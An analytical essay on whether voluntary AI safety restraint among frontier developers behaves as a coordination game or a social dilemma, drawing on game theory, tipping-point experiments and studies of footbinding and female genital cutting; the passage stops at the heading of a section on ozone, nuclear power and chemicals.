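# Are AI restraint norms coordination games or social dilemmas?

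## When a restraint norm can spread by itself and when it cannot

An AI restraint norm is a shared practice of not doing something profitable with AI, or doing it more slowly, for the sake of safety. For example, a company might refuse to sell its model for a certain military use, or delay a release until testers have finished looking for dangerous abilities. The companies that matter most are the few frontier developers, which build models at or near the most capable level. Some people hope restraint will spread among them by tipping, meaning that once enough developers restrain themselves, the rest find it in their interest to follow. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two cases. The hope is reasonable in a coordination game, where each party wants to do what enough of the others do, so more than one pattern of behavior can be stable.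 It fails in a social dilemma, where each party does better by not restraining itself whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone showed restraint.

Suppose a developer is considering a promise to delay every major release by three months, to give outside testers time with the model. It will lose sales and perhaps its lead. Its four rivals may make the same promise, or they may use the three months to take its customers. The developer could have that worry in either a coordination game or a social dilemma. The two games differ in what it would want to do if all four rivals made the promise and kept it. In a coordination game it would still want to keep its own promise, whereas in a social dilemma it would want to break it and use their delay to get ahead.

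Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that restraint is a social dilemma, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the two-party form. Axios reasoned that a lab that slowed down alone would lose out. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The risk of losing out is a good reason to want such a framework, but it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that restrains itself alone can also lose out in a coordination game.

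### Two developers

When two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, there are four possible payoffs for each. A developer gets T (temptation) if it races while its rival holds back, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it alone holds back. In the simplest version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Racing is then better for each developer whatever its rival does, because it brings T rather than R if the rival holds back and P rather than S if the rival races. Two developers who each reason correctly will therefore both race and get P, though both prefer R.

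In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff, S is the lowest, and T and P fall between them. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a hunter gets 4 from a joint stag hunt, 3 from a hare and 0 from waiting for the stag by himself. A hunter who is sure his partner will hunt the stag does the same, and one who is sure his partner will go after a hare does that instead. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice.

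Players in a stag hunt can still fail to cooperate. With those numbers, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the hunter thinks the chance that his partner will turn up is above three in four, and a cautious person may not. The hunters' problem is a lack of assurance, so inspections, hotlines and public pledges can be enough to bring about joint restraint in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who is certain that his partner will stay silent still does better by confessing, so these measures achieve nothing unless they also change what a developer gains by abandoning restraint.

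### Many developers

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) examines what happens in these games when many people choose. It begins with Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player whose brain was injured by a stick, and with the reasons other players gave Newsweek for not wearing helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said that he went without "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. The complaint about disadvantage suggests a social dilemma, while the remark about the other guys could fit a coordination game. Either game would leave all the players without helmets.

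For each possible number of others making a choice, Schelling compared what one person would get by making it too with what he would get by not making it. Let d(k) be the net gain from restraint when k other developers restrain themselves, which is what one developer gets by restraining itself minus what it gets by not doing so. With two developers, d(0) is S − P and d(1) is R − T. Both are negative in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt d(0) is negative and d(1) is positive.

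The same check works for any number of developers. If d(k) is negative for every k, and everybody prefers joint restraint to none, the developers are in a social dilemma. If d(k) starts negative and ends positive as k rises, they are in a many-player stag hunt. If it starts positive and ends negative, they are in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a many-player version of chicken, in which each driver wants to swerve only if the other does not.

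### Growing more attractive is not enough

People who hope for tipping often point out that restraint gets easier as others take it up. Testing tools get cheaper, customers get used to delays, and restrained developers have fewer reckless competitors. In *Social Reinforcement*, the economists Heal and Kunreuther (2007) call this property increasing differences. They define it as a party's gain from switching rising by at least a fixed amount each time another party switches. In one of their examples, unleaded petrol, the United States bore the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries, which made it easier for other countries to adopt the fuel.

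Tipping requires more than increasing differences. Heal and Kunreuther also assume that the game has two stable patterns, one in which nobody switches and one in which everybody does, and they explain that "the payoff from the change has to be positive for every agent" before the system can tip. The net gain d(k) therefore has to cross zero as well as rise.

An example with five identical developers shows the difference between those two conditions. An unrestrained developer gets a payoff of 2 for each restrained rival, because it shares in the benefits of a safer industry. Restraint reduces its payoff by 5, but by 1 less for each restrained rival. With k restrained rivals, restraint therefore changes its payoff by d(k) = −5 + k.

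| Rivals that restrain themselves (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without restraint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Payoff with restraint | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Net gain from restraint, d(k) | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

This is a social dilemma, even though restraint becomes more attractive with each developer that joins. Five restrained developers get 7 each, while five unrestrained ones get 0. But the fifth developer still loses 1 by joining the other four, so under full restraint any developer can raise its payoff from 7 to 8 by leaving. Each of the remaining four then gets 4 by staying or 6 by leaving, and the incentive to leave persists until no developer is restrained.

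Schelling described a case in which the advantage of defecting shrinks as more people cooperate but never disappears, and observed that the inducement needed to keep people cooperating shrinks too. Here the first developer would need more than 5 to restrain itself, whereas anything over 1 would keep all five restrained once they had joined. Somebody would have to keep providing that inducement, because each developer would still gain by defecting without it.

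In a ten-agent example from Heal and Kunreuther, each agent can stay put, which is worth 0.91 times the agent's number, or switch, which is worth 1 for every other agent that has switched. They list "everybody switches" among the equilibria, but by their own figures it is not one, because agent 10 gets 9 by switching with everybody else and 9.1 by staying put. Once agent 10 stays put, agent 9 would get 8 by switching and 8.19 by staying put, so it stays put too, and the rest follow in order. A single agent with a net gain of -0.1 from switching thus brings down a norm that the other nine would otherwise have kept, even though increasing differences hold throughout. In the journal version of the paper, Heal and Kunreuther (2010) say of a simplified, symmetric case that increasing differences must be "sufficiently large" for tipping. How large depends on the loss that the most reluctant party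 would suffer by going first. Each of the five developers above would lose 5 by restraining itself alone, and that loss shrinks by 1 for each rival that does the same, so a developer would need more than five restrained rivals to gain from restraint, and it has only four rivals.

Partial agreements are still possible in a social dilemma. Three of the five developers can make a pact that gives each of them 1, which is more than the 0 they would get if nobody restrained itself. Schelling calls a coalition of this size viable, though its members will resent the two outsiders, who get 6 each without restraining themselves. A member that left would get 4 instead of 1, so the pact needs an enforceable contract, coercion, or what Schelling calls a golden rule to keep its members in.

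He also noticed that such a coalition can be too large. With three developers firmly committed, the two outsiders are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other (T = 8, R = 7, P = 6, S = 4) and have a reason to make a pact of their own. With four committed, the last one gets 8 by staying out and would get only 7 by joining. A campaign that signs up four of the five without conditions therefore gives up whatever might have persuaded the fifth to join.

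The remedy is a conditional commitment, a promise to restrain oneself if, or only as long as, named others do the same. If the four had promised to hold back only while the fifth did, the fifth would be choosing between payoffs of 7 and 0. Schelling lists this as one way out of a dilemma. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, since a developer that abandons restraint this year may be worse off for it next year. A dilemma controlled by conditional promises looks much like a coordination game from outside. But its restraint is more fragile, because the promises work only if the others can see a breach and are ready to respond by doing the dangerous thing themselves.

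Whether restraint can sustain itself may also depend on the number of developers. Schelling describes the many-player prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium", meaning that it may be a tipping game with too few people in it. If d(k) = −5 + k still holds and two more developers join the original five, the seventh gains 1 by also showing restraint when its six rivals do, so universal restraint sustains itself. The AI frontier may have too few companies for this to happen. This reasoning requires the net gain to depend on the number of restrained developers rather than their share, and Schelling warns that it often will not. However, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda, one of the researchers behind a formal model of the AI race, says that each additional firm makes the race riskier.

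### Forces that move the net gain

Now suppose that an unrestrained developer suffers a penalty for lagging, equal to 1 for each rival that has adopted the norm. The net gain from restraint becomes −5, −3, −1, +1 and +3 as the number of restrained rivals rises from zero to four, so it turns positive at three. The two stable patterns are no developers restrained and all five restrained. No developer incurs the penalty in either pattern, because it applies only when some developers are restrained and others are not.

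The tipping point, the number of adopters beyond which the remaining parties gain by adopting too, is three. If three of the five developers have irreversibly committed to restraint, each of the other two gains 1 by joining. Once both have joined, every developer gains 3 by staying, so the original three no longer need their commitment. If the three are only trying restraint out, each has just two restrained rivals, so its net gain from restraint is −1 and it does better to leave. After one leaves, the net gain is −3 for the next, which has one restrained rival, and −5 for the last, which has none, so all three leave. The norm would survive if an outsider joined before anyone left, because four developers can sustain it without commitment. But if all five reconsider at the same time, the three leave as the other two join, and those two leave in the following round.

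Even here, the first two adopters lose until a third joins them. A lone adopter is 5 worse off than if nobody had adopted, and two adopters are each 2 worse off. Heal and Kunreuther therefore see a place for an outside subsidy or penalty aimed only at the group whose switch will bring the others along. In their symmetric case, the best group consists of the parties whose switching adds most to everybody else's gain. If the largest developer's restraint counted as much as that of two ordinary developers, it and one other could tip the remaining three.

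Real developers differ, and the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that small differences between people can greatly change what a group does. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does, the point at which acting becomes a net benefit to them. He imagined a hundred people in a square with riot thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first person. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, even though the two crowds are nearly identical.

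In general, the share of people taking part at the next step is the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level of participation, and the process settles when participation stops changing. Granovetter also gave his hundred people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grows, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly a hundred once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Similarly, five developers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would all adopt a norm, but if the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would adopt it. The lack of adoption in the second industry would therefore not show that it cared much less about safety.

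A lone adopter can also result from a reward for standing out, which is a benefit of adoption that shrinks as more others adopt the norm. Suppose the original dilemma also gives a restrained developer a reward of 6 if it has no restrained rivals, 3 if it has one, and nothing if it has more. The net gain from adopting is then +1, −1, −3, −2, −1 as the number of restrained rivals rises from zero to four. One developer adopts willingly, but nobody follows, because each of the other four gets 2 by staying as it is and would get 1 by joining. Everyone would still prefer universal restraint, at 7 each, but nothing in the game leads there, so the first adoption is not a sign that the norm will spread.

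A flat fine of 6 on every unrestrained developer turns the net gain from restraint into +1, +2, +3, +4, +5. Each developer then gains from restraint at every k, regardless of who goes first or what anyone expects, so no tipping is needed. A fine below 1 leaves the dilemma in place. A fine between 1 and 5 creates a tipping point. At 3.5, for example, the net gain is −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5, +2.5, so two committed developers can bring in the other three. No developer would go first because of this fine, but it would keep the norm in place once all had joined.

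| Force added to the original dilemma | d(0) | d(1) | d(2) | d(3) | d(4) | Stable number of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty for lagging | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 0 or 5 |
| Reward for standing out | +1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Penalty and reward together | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| Flat fine of 6 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | 5 |

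The combination of penalty and reward may be the most realistic case. One developer adopts the norm to stand out, a second is indifferent, and a third would lose by joining, although a fourth and fifth would gain by joining if the third did. The norm starts to spread but stalls before the third developer joins. Granovetter restricted his models to people whose net benefit crosses zero once. He suspected that some people's net benefit crosses zero more than once where participation rises and falls in an otherwise stable situation.

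### Reputation, recruiting, customers and law

Four forces could supply such rewards and penalties in AI, and none of them changes in a fixed way as more developers adopt a norm. Reputation is the clearest example. A developer may win a lot of praise if it is the only one that publishes its safety tests, but the fifth to publish will win very little. Once reporters start listing the companies that have not published, however, reputation becomes a penalty for lagging, and it hurts a company more to be the only one listed than to be one of four. Reputation can also count against early adopters. Macy and Evtushenko, who revised Granovetter's model, include fear of social disapproval among the obstacles to collective behaviour. Schelling remarked that wearing a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the one his league requires. Similarly,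 investors may suspect that a developer that slows down by choice has actually fallen behind.

A limited number of researchers want to work under a strict policy. If only one developer has such a policy, it can recruit from all of them, but a second would have to share them, so the recruiting advantage shrinks as more developers adopt the policy. Once most developers have it, however, staff at a holdout have several other places to work, which makes their threats to resign more credible.

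Customers could behave much like recruits. A bank might pay extra for the one supplier that submits to outside testing, and once several suppliers do, the bank can make testing a condition of the contract. Other customers want exactly what the norm forbids, and with them a developer's net gain from restraint falls with every rival that adopts the norm. In Schelling's whaling example, the more the other boats limit their catch, the more whales are left for the boat that stays outside the agreement. Similarly, if four developers turn down a lucrative contract, the fifth can have it without bidding against anyone.

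Law acts as the flat fine if regulators can detect breaches and treat every developer alike. But a legislature may also wait until most companies follow a practice before requiring it of the rest, in which case the law is another penalty for lagging. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the companies should have asked for a flat penalty long ago. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, and that as things stood all of them "succumb to the incentives". In terms of net gain, he thinks it stayed below zero for every developer and only compulsion would have raised it.

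### Signs to look for in real cases

Evidence about d(k) has to come from what companies do. Their accounts don't show it, and their executives may not know it. Executives also have reasons to call their situation a dilemma when they want a law and a coordination game when they want to avoid one.

Granovetter proposed reading thresholds from the order of adoption, so that a company which adopts after two others gets a threshold of two. He warned that chance events and poor information would distort the result. A worse problem, which he took from the sociologist Max Weber, is that people who act at the same time may not be influencing one another. When people open their umbrellas at the start of a shower, they are responding to the rain. Five developers that publish safety policies in the month of a government summit may likewise be responding to the summit. There is stronger evidence that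 developers are following one another when adoptions are spread out, when no new outside pressure explains the later ones, and when the late adopters were visibly losing staff or contracts before they adopted. If one company adopts and no other follows for several years, that is consistent with either a reward for standing out or a gap in the thresholds, meaning that no company is willing to adopt after just one other.

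Different parts of a norm can also be different games. Suppose that publishing a policy lowers a developer's payoff by 1, obeying it when it demands a delay lowers the payoff by 5, and each restrained rival adds 1 in either case. With zero to four restrained rivals, the net gain from publishing is −1, 0, +1, +2, +3, so two committed publishers can tip the rest. For delay, it is the original −5 to −1. The same reinforcement can therefore spread publication through the whole industry without changing whether developers delay. Visibility widens this gap, because rivals and reporters can see a published policy far more easily than they can see whether a company ran the tests in full. The number of adopters is therefore weak evidence of restraint until somebody has looked at what they gave up.

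Exits are more informative than adoptions because a company usually leaves when restraint has become expensive. If the penalty for lagging is in force and all five developers have adopted the norm, one departure gives the others no reason to follow. The remaining four still gain 1 each by staying, and the one that left would gain 3 by returning. If two leave at once, the remaining three each have a net gain of −1 from staying, and the norm unravels. Under a flat fine, a company that leaves pays the fine, but its exit doesn't change the others' incentives. Where the norm rested on a reward for standing out, a rival may well adopt restraint after the sole adopter leaves. A wave of departures after a single exit is harder to interpret, because it can come from a coordination game close to its tipping point or from a dilemma in which conditional commitments had sustained restraint. The wording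 of the commitments helps distinguish the two, since companies that promised restraint only as long as others kept to it would be acting on those terms by leaving.

The best test of whether a norm can sustain itself is whether it survives after the pressure that produced it ends. A temporary fine of 6 brings in all five developers, with or without a penalty for lagging. After the fine ends, the norm survives if the penalty applies, because each developer still has a net gain of 3 from staying, but it fails without the penalty, because staying then has a net loss of 1. Real pressure seldom ends so clearly. A scandal fades over months, and a government that drops one rule may be drafting another. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a government, a large customer or a group of employees visibly stopped applying pressure and left the companies free to choose again.

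## Experiments and field studies on whether norms tip

Companies rarely reveal what they would gain or lose by following a norm, but researchers can set those gains and losses in a laboratory. Two teams did this and found that a minority can overturn an established norm, but both used payoffs under which the new norm would sustain itself once established. Studies of harmful traditions and of behavior that leaves the individual worse off give less reason to expect tipping.

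### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

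The researchers then added confederates, who used a new name in every round whatever their partners did. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five they made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name each time. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

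A player who wants to match his partners should use the new name only if at least half of them are likely to use it. A quarter is still enough to tip the group because players judge by their recent encounters, in which the new name is sometimes overrepresented by chance. Centola and colleagues assumed that each player picks the name that would have earned him the most in his last dozen or so encounters, and this rule correctly predicted 80% of choices. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a player who remembers 12 encounters will find the new name in a majority of them about 1.4% of the time. With a minority of 15%, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Each player who switches makes the new name a little more common for everybody else, and if the minority is large enough, players switch to the new name faster than they switch back. In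 the researchers' simulations, the critical share approaches 24.3% in large populations. It is higher if people have longer memories, but it stays well below half.

The study's best-known result, the 25% figure, cannot simply be applied to restraint that requires a sacrifice. The experiment rewarded participants for matching, and neither name was worse to use than the other, so once everybody used the new name, nobody had a reason to go back. Switching was therefore bound to become worthwhile once enough people had switched, and the experiment measured how many committed people that took. In a social dilemma, switching never becomes worthwhile for the individual, however many others switch. Memory would also have a weaker effect in AI, because developers do not meet rivals one at a time in private and so are unlikely to mistake a minority for a majority.

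Centola and colleagues warned that the 25% threshold is not universal. When they modeled players who are biased toward the established name, they found that the minority needed to change it would be only slightly larger. But such a bias only delays a switch that benefits players once enough others have made it.

### When it is costly to differ from others

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that people come to have good reason to abandon. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and it became the norm. Then one person after another began to earn more from green, until green was better for all. Partners who chose different colors each paid a penalty that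 grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other color, so the first people to try green paid the most.

Let x be the share of people who choose green, b the extra reward from choosing one's preferred color, and p the largest possible penalty. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of people choosing the other color. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − x and then pays p(1 − x), so the expected penalty is p(1 − x)². For someone who chooses blue, it is px². For someone who prefers green, the net gain from choosing it is therefore b − p(1 − x)² + px², or b − p(1 − 2x). This gain is zero at x = 0.5 − 0.5b/p, the tipping threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use. A larger benefit or a smaller penalty lowers the threshold.

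Some people will switch before that point because they think their example will speed up the change. If a person expects switching now to bring the change forward by γ rounds, their personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. In a society with a tipping threshold of 43%, going first makes sense only for someone who expects to bring the change forward by about six rounds. At 30%, one and a half rounds are enough, and at 23%, less than one. On plausible assumptions about how these beliefs vary, the researchers expected nearly every society to tip when the threshold was below 35% and hardly any when it was much higher.

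| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
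| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The 96% in the paper's abstract refers to these 24 societies, not all 54. The model was wrong about one society, which had a threshold of 23% and stayed with blue. The researchers estimated two of the model's parameters from the data, which makes a good fit easier, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the rest.

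When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time. Five of the six societies stayed stuck with a color most members no longer wanted. People who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to vote for a higher one. Andreoni and colleagues think the participants were trying to avoid the cost of the transition. Something similar could happen in an industry where investors and rivals punish any company that departs from common practice. Such punishment would protect an existing restraint norm, but it would also keep companies racing where racing is the common practice.

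The last five conditions left the threshold at or near its baseline and were meant to change people's expectations or their willingness to lead. A single poll in period 14 tipped five of six societies, although it changed nobody's payoff. Instant feedback made attempts at change rarer, probably because would-be leaders learned at once that most people were still choosing blue. Rewarding the four earliest movers produced a group of leaders in every society, but half of those societies never tipped. The reward gave nothing to the slightly less willing people whom the leaders needed to join them next. Across all the conditions, most leaders would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even where the change succeeded.

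These results suggest that shared knowledge of what others want can help a group get out of a bad pattern. But the participants were in a coordination game. In a social dilemma, a poll showing that all developers would like to slow down would not be enough to make them do so.

### Costly behavior and mixed preferences

A situation that is a social dilemma in terms of money can still be a coordination game for people who care about fairness. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) gives the example of taking an eight-hour train ride instead of a two-hour flight. A purely selfish traveler flies no matter how many others take the train, but a traveler who dislikes taking advantage of other people may choose the train if enough others do.

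In the two-person version, cooperating costs c and produces a benefit b, which the two share equally. The benefit is larger than c but smaller than 2c, so each person loses c − b/2 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Now suppose that people also dislike being worse off than the other person, with strength α, and dislike being better off, with strength β. Someone who defects against a cooperator ends up ahead by c, which bothers him by βc. If βc is larger than c − b/2, he would rather cooperate with a cooperator. He will then do so if he thinks the chance that the other person cooperates is at least

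q* = [2c(1 + α) − b] / [2c(α + β)].

With c = 10, b = 16 and both α and β at 0.5, the threshold is 70%. If the shared benefit falls to 12, cooperating means giving up more, and the threshold rises to 90%. If the benefit stays at 16 but β is only 0.1, the person never cooperates, because defecting gains him 2 and causes him only 1 in discomfort. A company that answers to its shareholders may have a β close to zero, in which case employees, customers or the law would have to give it a reason to cooperate.

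People differ in how much they care about fairness, so a population has a range of thresholds. Berger and colleagues describe three such populations. When a behavior demands little, such as turning off the lights in a public bathroom, most thresholds are low, and in their example slightly more than 10% of people can bring in everyone else. For a moderately demanding behavior, such as taking bottles to a recycling point, the tipping point is 50%. For avoiding flights it is 90%, and the same campaign effort persuades fewer people even though more must be persuaded before the rest will follow. If enough of the population would never cooperate, there is no tipping point.

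A campaign can even reduce cooperation if it tells everybody how many people are cooperating. Those who had underestimated the number may start to cooperate, but those who had overestimated it may stop. If more stop than start, the next figure will be lower and may discourage others. Berger and colleagues cite a study in which two cafeterias told customers what share of coffee was sold in reusable mugs. Mug use rose in the cafeteria where it was already fairly common and fell in the one where it was rare. An audit of AI safety commitments could have either effect. A developer that had been testing its models thoroughly because it believed its rivals were doing the same might stop if the audit found they were not.

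A campaign's effect also depends on whom it persuades. Recruiting the most willing people adds those who would soon have joined anyway and leaves a more reluctant group to be tipped. Targeting reluctant people is more useful if the campaign can persuade them, but it may well fail. Berger and colleagues consider random selection a reasonable compromise. They also point out that if a subsidy produced the change, thresholds may return to their old level when the subsidy ends, or rise higher if the money has displaced people's own motivation.

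### Footbinding and the idea of a pledge

The most influential real-world case for tipping is footbinding in China. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that footbinding was a convention, meaning a stable pattern in a coordination game. Families bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well, and a family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's marriage prospects. The custom lasted about a thousand years, surviving an imperial ban in 1665, and then disappeared within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919.

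Mackie gave much of the credit for ending footbinding to associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries founded the first in 1874 for their converts, and one founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The promise about sons changed the payoffs because it helped families that stopped binding find husbands for their daughters. A restraint pledge by AI developers has no similar effect unless it also brings them a benefit, such as customers who promise to buy only from developers that sign.

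The speed of the change fits a tipping process, but it is weak evidence of one. China went through a revolution in those years, and the new republic banned footbinding in 1912, successfully in many places. Families might have been responding to those events rather than to one another.

Mackie thought that female genital cutting, the removal or injury of parts of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons, was the same kind of convention. He noted that it affected 99% of women in the parts of Sudan where it was practiced, and predicted that pledge associations would help end it. He added in a later essay, *Female Genital Cutting*, that the critical mass need not be a majority. Development agencies adopted the idea and spent millions of dollars a year on programs based on it. Their staff tried to persuade enough families in a community to stop, then held a public festival where those families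 declared their decision. The remaining families were supposed to follow to protect their own daughters' marriage prospects.

### Looking for coordination in 45 communities

In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the manuscript of a 2015 *Science* article, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues worked out what the convention account implies and tested it. In their model, a successful marriage is worth b to a family, and cutting subtracts c. Marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share x of families cut their daughters, cutting brings an expected xb − c and not cutting brings (1 − x)b. The two are equal when x is (b + c)/(2b). With b = 4 and c = 1, this is 62.5%. Every family does better by cutting above that level and by stopping below it, so if a program persuaded more than 37.5% of families to stop together, the rest could follow on their own.

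No mixture of the two practices is stable in this model, so communities should have cutting rates close to zero or close to 100%. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, where about 2,300 girls were starting primary school in 2013. They did not want to rely on parents, who might give outsiders a false answer. In Gezira, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood. Traces stay on the toenails for weeks, so photographers took pictures of the girls' feet. Doctors also added a question about cutting to the routine school medical examination.

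One community had an estimated rate of 100%. The other 44 fell in between, and the researchers ranked them from lowest to highest and found no gap. They then compared three statistical models, using a measure that penalizes extra parameters and gives better models a lower score. A model in which every community has the same rate scored 434. A model with one high-rate and one low-rate kind of community scored 320. The best model, which let every community have its own rate, scored 270. The two-kinds model was a strict version of the convention account because it allowed no variation within each kind. A looser version might have scored better, but it would still require a gap, and the ordered rates do not show one.

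The researchers anticipated the objection that a village could have an intermediate cutting rate because it contains two groups that never intermarry, one that always cuts and one that never does. They therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and some said no. The researchers also extended the model to let families form separate marriage groups within a community, and it still had no stable mixture.

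A test of attitudes avoided the question of boundaries. In an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect two ideas, 2,260 adults heard positive and negative words and saw drawings of cut and uncut girls. If some people lived under a cutting norm and others under a norm against it, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed only one. The average scores did vary with the communities' cutting rates, so the test measured something real, although noise in individual scores could have blurred two clusters into one.

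### Replies and later evidence

Defenders of the norm account reply that researchers have studied the wrong groups. Orchid Project, a campaign group, made this argument in its *Commentary on article in Nature Ecology and Evolution* (2017) against a different study, which had defined groups by ethnicity. It holds that the relevant group is a family's reference group, meaning everyone whose opinion the family considers when deciding about cutting. A reference group may be smaller than a village or spread over several. The attitude test in Sudan partly answers this objection, because it didn't require knowing who belonged to which group.

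People may also face pressure to conform that has little to do with marriage. *The role of older women in contesting norms*, a study of focus groups in Senegal and the Gambia, found that uncut girls and women faced ostracism and pressure from their peers. This supports the view that social expectations matter, but if everybody responded to such pressure in the same way, communities should still cut either nearly all girls or almost none.

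A more serious difficulty is that people may respond to one another without nearly all of them ending up doing the same thing. In *Persistent norms and tipping points*, Novak studied data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso and argued that families have different thresholds for stopping. In a hypothetical village, 40% of families will not cut whatever others do, 40% will always cut, and 20% will stop if at least half of the village has stopped. The cutting rate can then settle at 60% or at 40%. The village has a tipping point, but reaching it changes the behavior of only a fifth of families. The Sudanese data are therefore strong evidence against a simple convention in which all families have the same incentives, but much weaker evidence against social influence in general.

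Efferson and colleagues accept part of this. They stress that coordination could still matter for some families, and Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the study did not test any interventions. Vogt said in a University of Zurich statement that a public declaration may simply attract families already inclined to stop and have little effect on those with private reasons to continue. The same doubt applies to voluntary AI safety pledges.

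A later experiment suggests that both kinds of reason matter. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe four films they made about a Sudanese family and showed in 122 communities. In one film, the characters argue about female genital cutting in terms of health, religion and femininity. In another they argue about it in terms of marriage prospects, a third combines both subjects, and the fourth does not mention cutting. A week after the screenings, the combined film had the clearest effect on attitudes toward uncut girls. The researchers did not measure whether families changed their behavior.

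In the newest large study, *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (2025), Myers, Gurmu and colleagues surveyed 5,163 adults in nine neighboring areas and mapped whom many of them talked to, respected and could borrow money from. People who favored cutting tended to be connected to one another in these networks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of social influence. But only 6.3% of adults wanted a daughter or daughter-in-law to be cut (1.4% to 12.1% across the nine areas), and only 0.5% thought their neighbors would approve. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of a coordination norm.

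That conclusion is less secure than the one from Sudan. One would also expect support close to zero everywhere if a convention had tipped some time earlier, and the practice had been declining in this population. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their views. In 2016, researchers using indirect questions had estimated support in the same population at 22%.

### Why AI developers are harder to test

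Efferson and colleagues could test the convention account because they had data on 45 communities, with about 50 girls in each, and a measure of behavior that did not rely on parents' reports. They also knew roughly which families could affect one another's payoffs, and had a second kind of evidence for cases where they might be wrong. But they observed each community at only one point in time, so they could not watch a norm spread or collapse.

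Frontier AI developers are like a single village with only a handful of families. If each of five developers independently had an 80% chance of adopting a norm, all five would adopt it about 33% of the time, so full adoption is weak evidence of coordination. If 50 families decided independently with the same probability, they would all make the same choice less than once in 50,000 times. Partial adoption among developers is also hard to interpret because it could reflect either a stalled norm or differences in cost.

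Researchers could treat each norm as a separate community and compare, for example, safety testing with limits on military use. But the same few companies would appear in every comparison, and one election or scandal could affect all the norms at once. The companies also differ far more in size and business than the families of one village, so researchers can infer little from one developer's choice about what another would gain from the same choice. Efferson and colleagues could compare villages, but with so few developers, researchers have to get much of their evidence from the sequence of decisions within each case.

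## Ozone, nuclear power and chemicals: three older attempts to make restraint sustain itself

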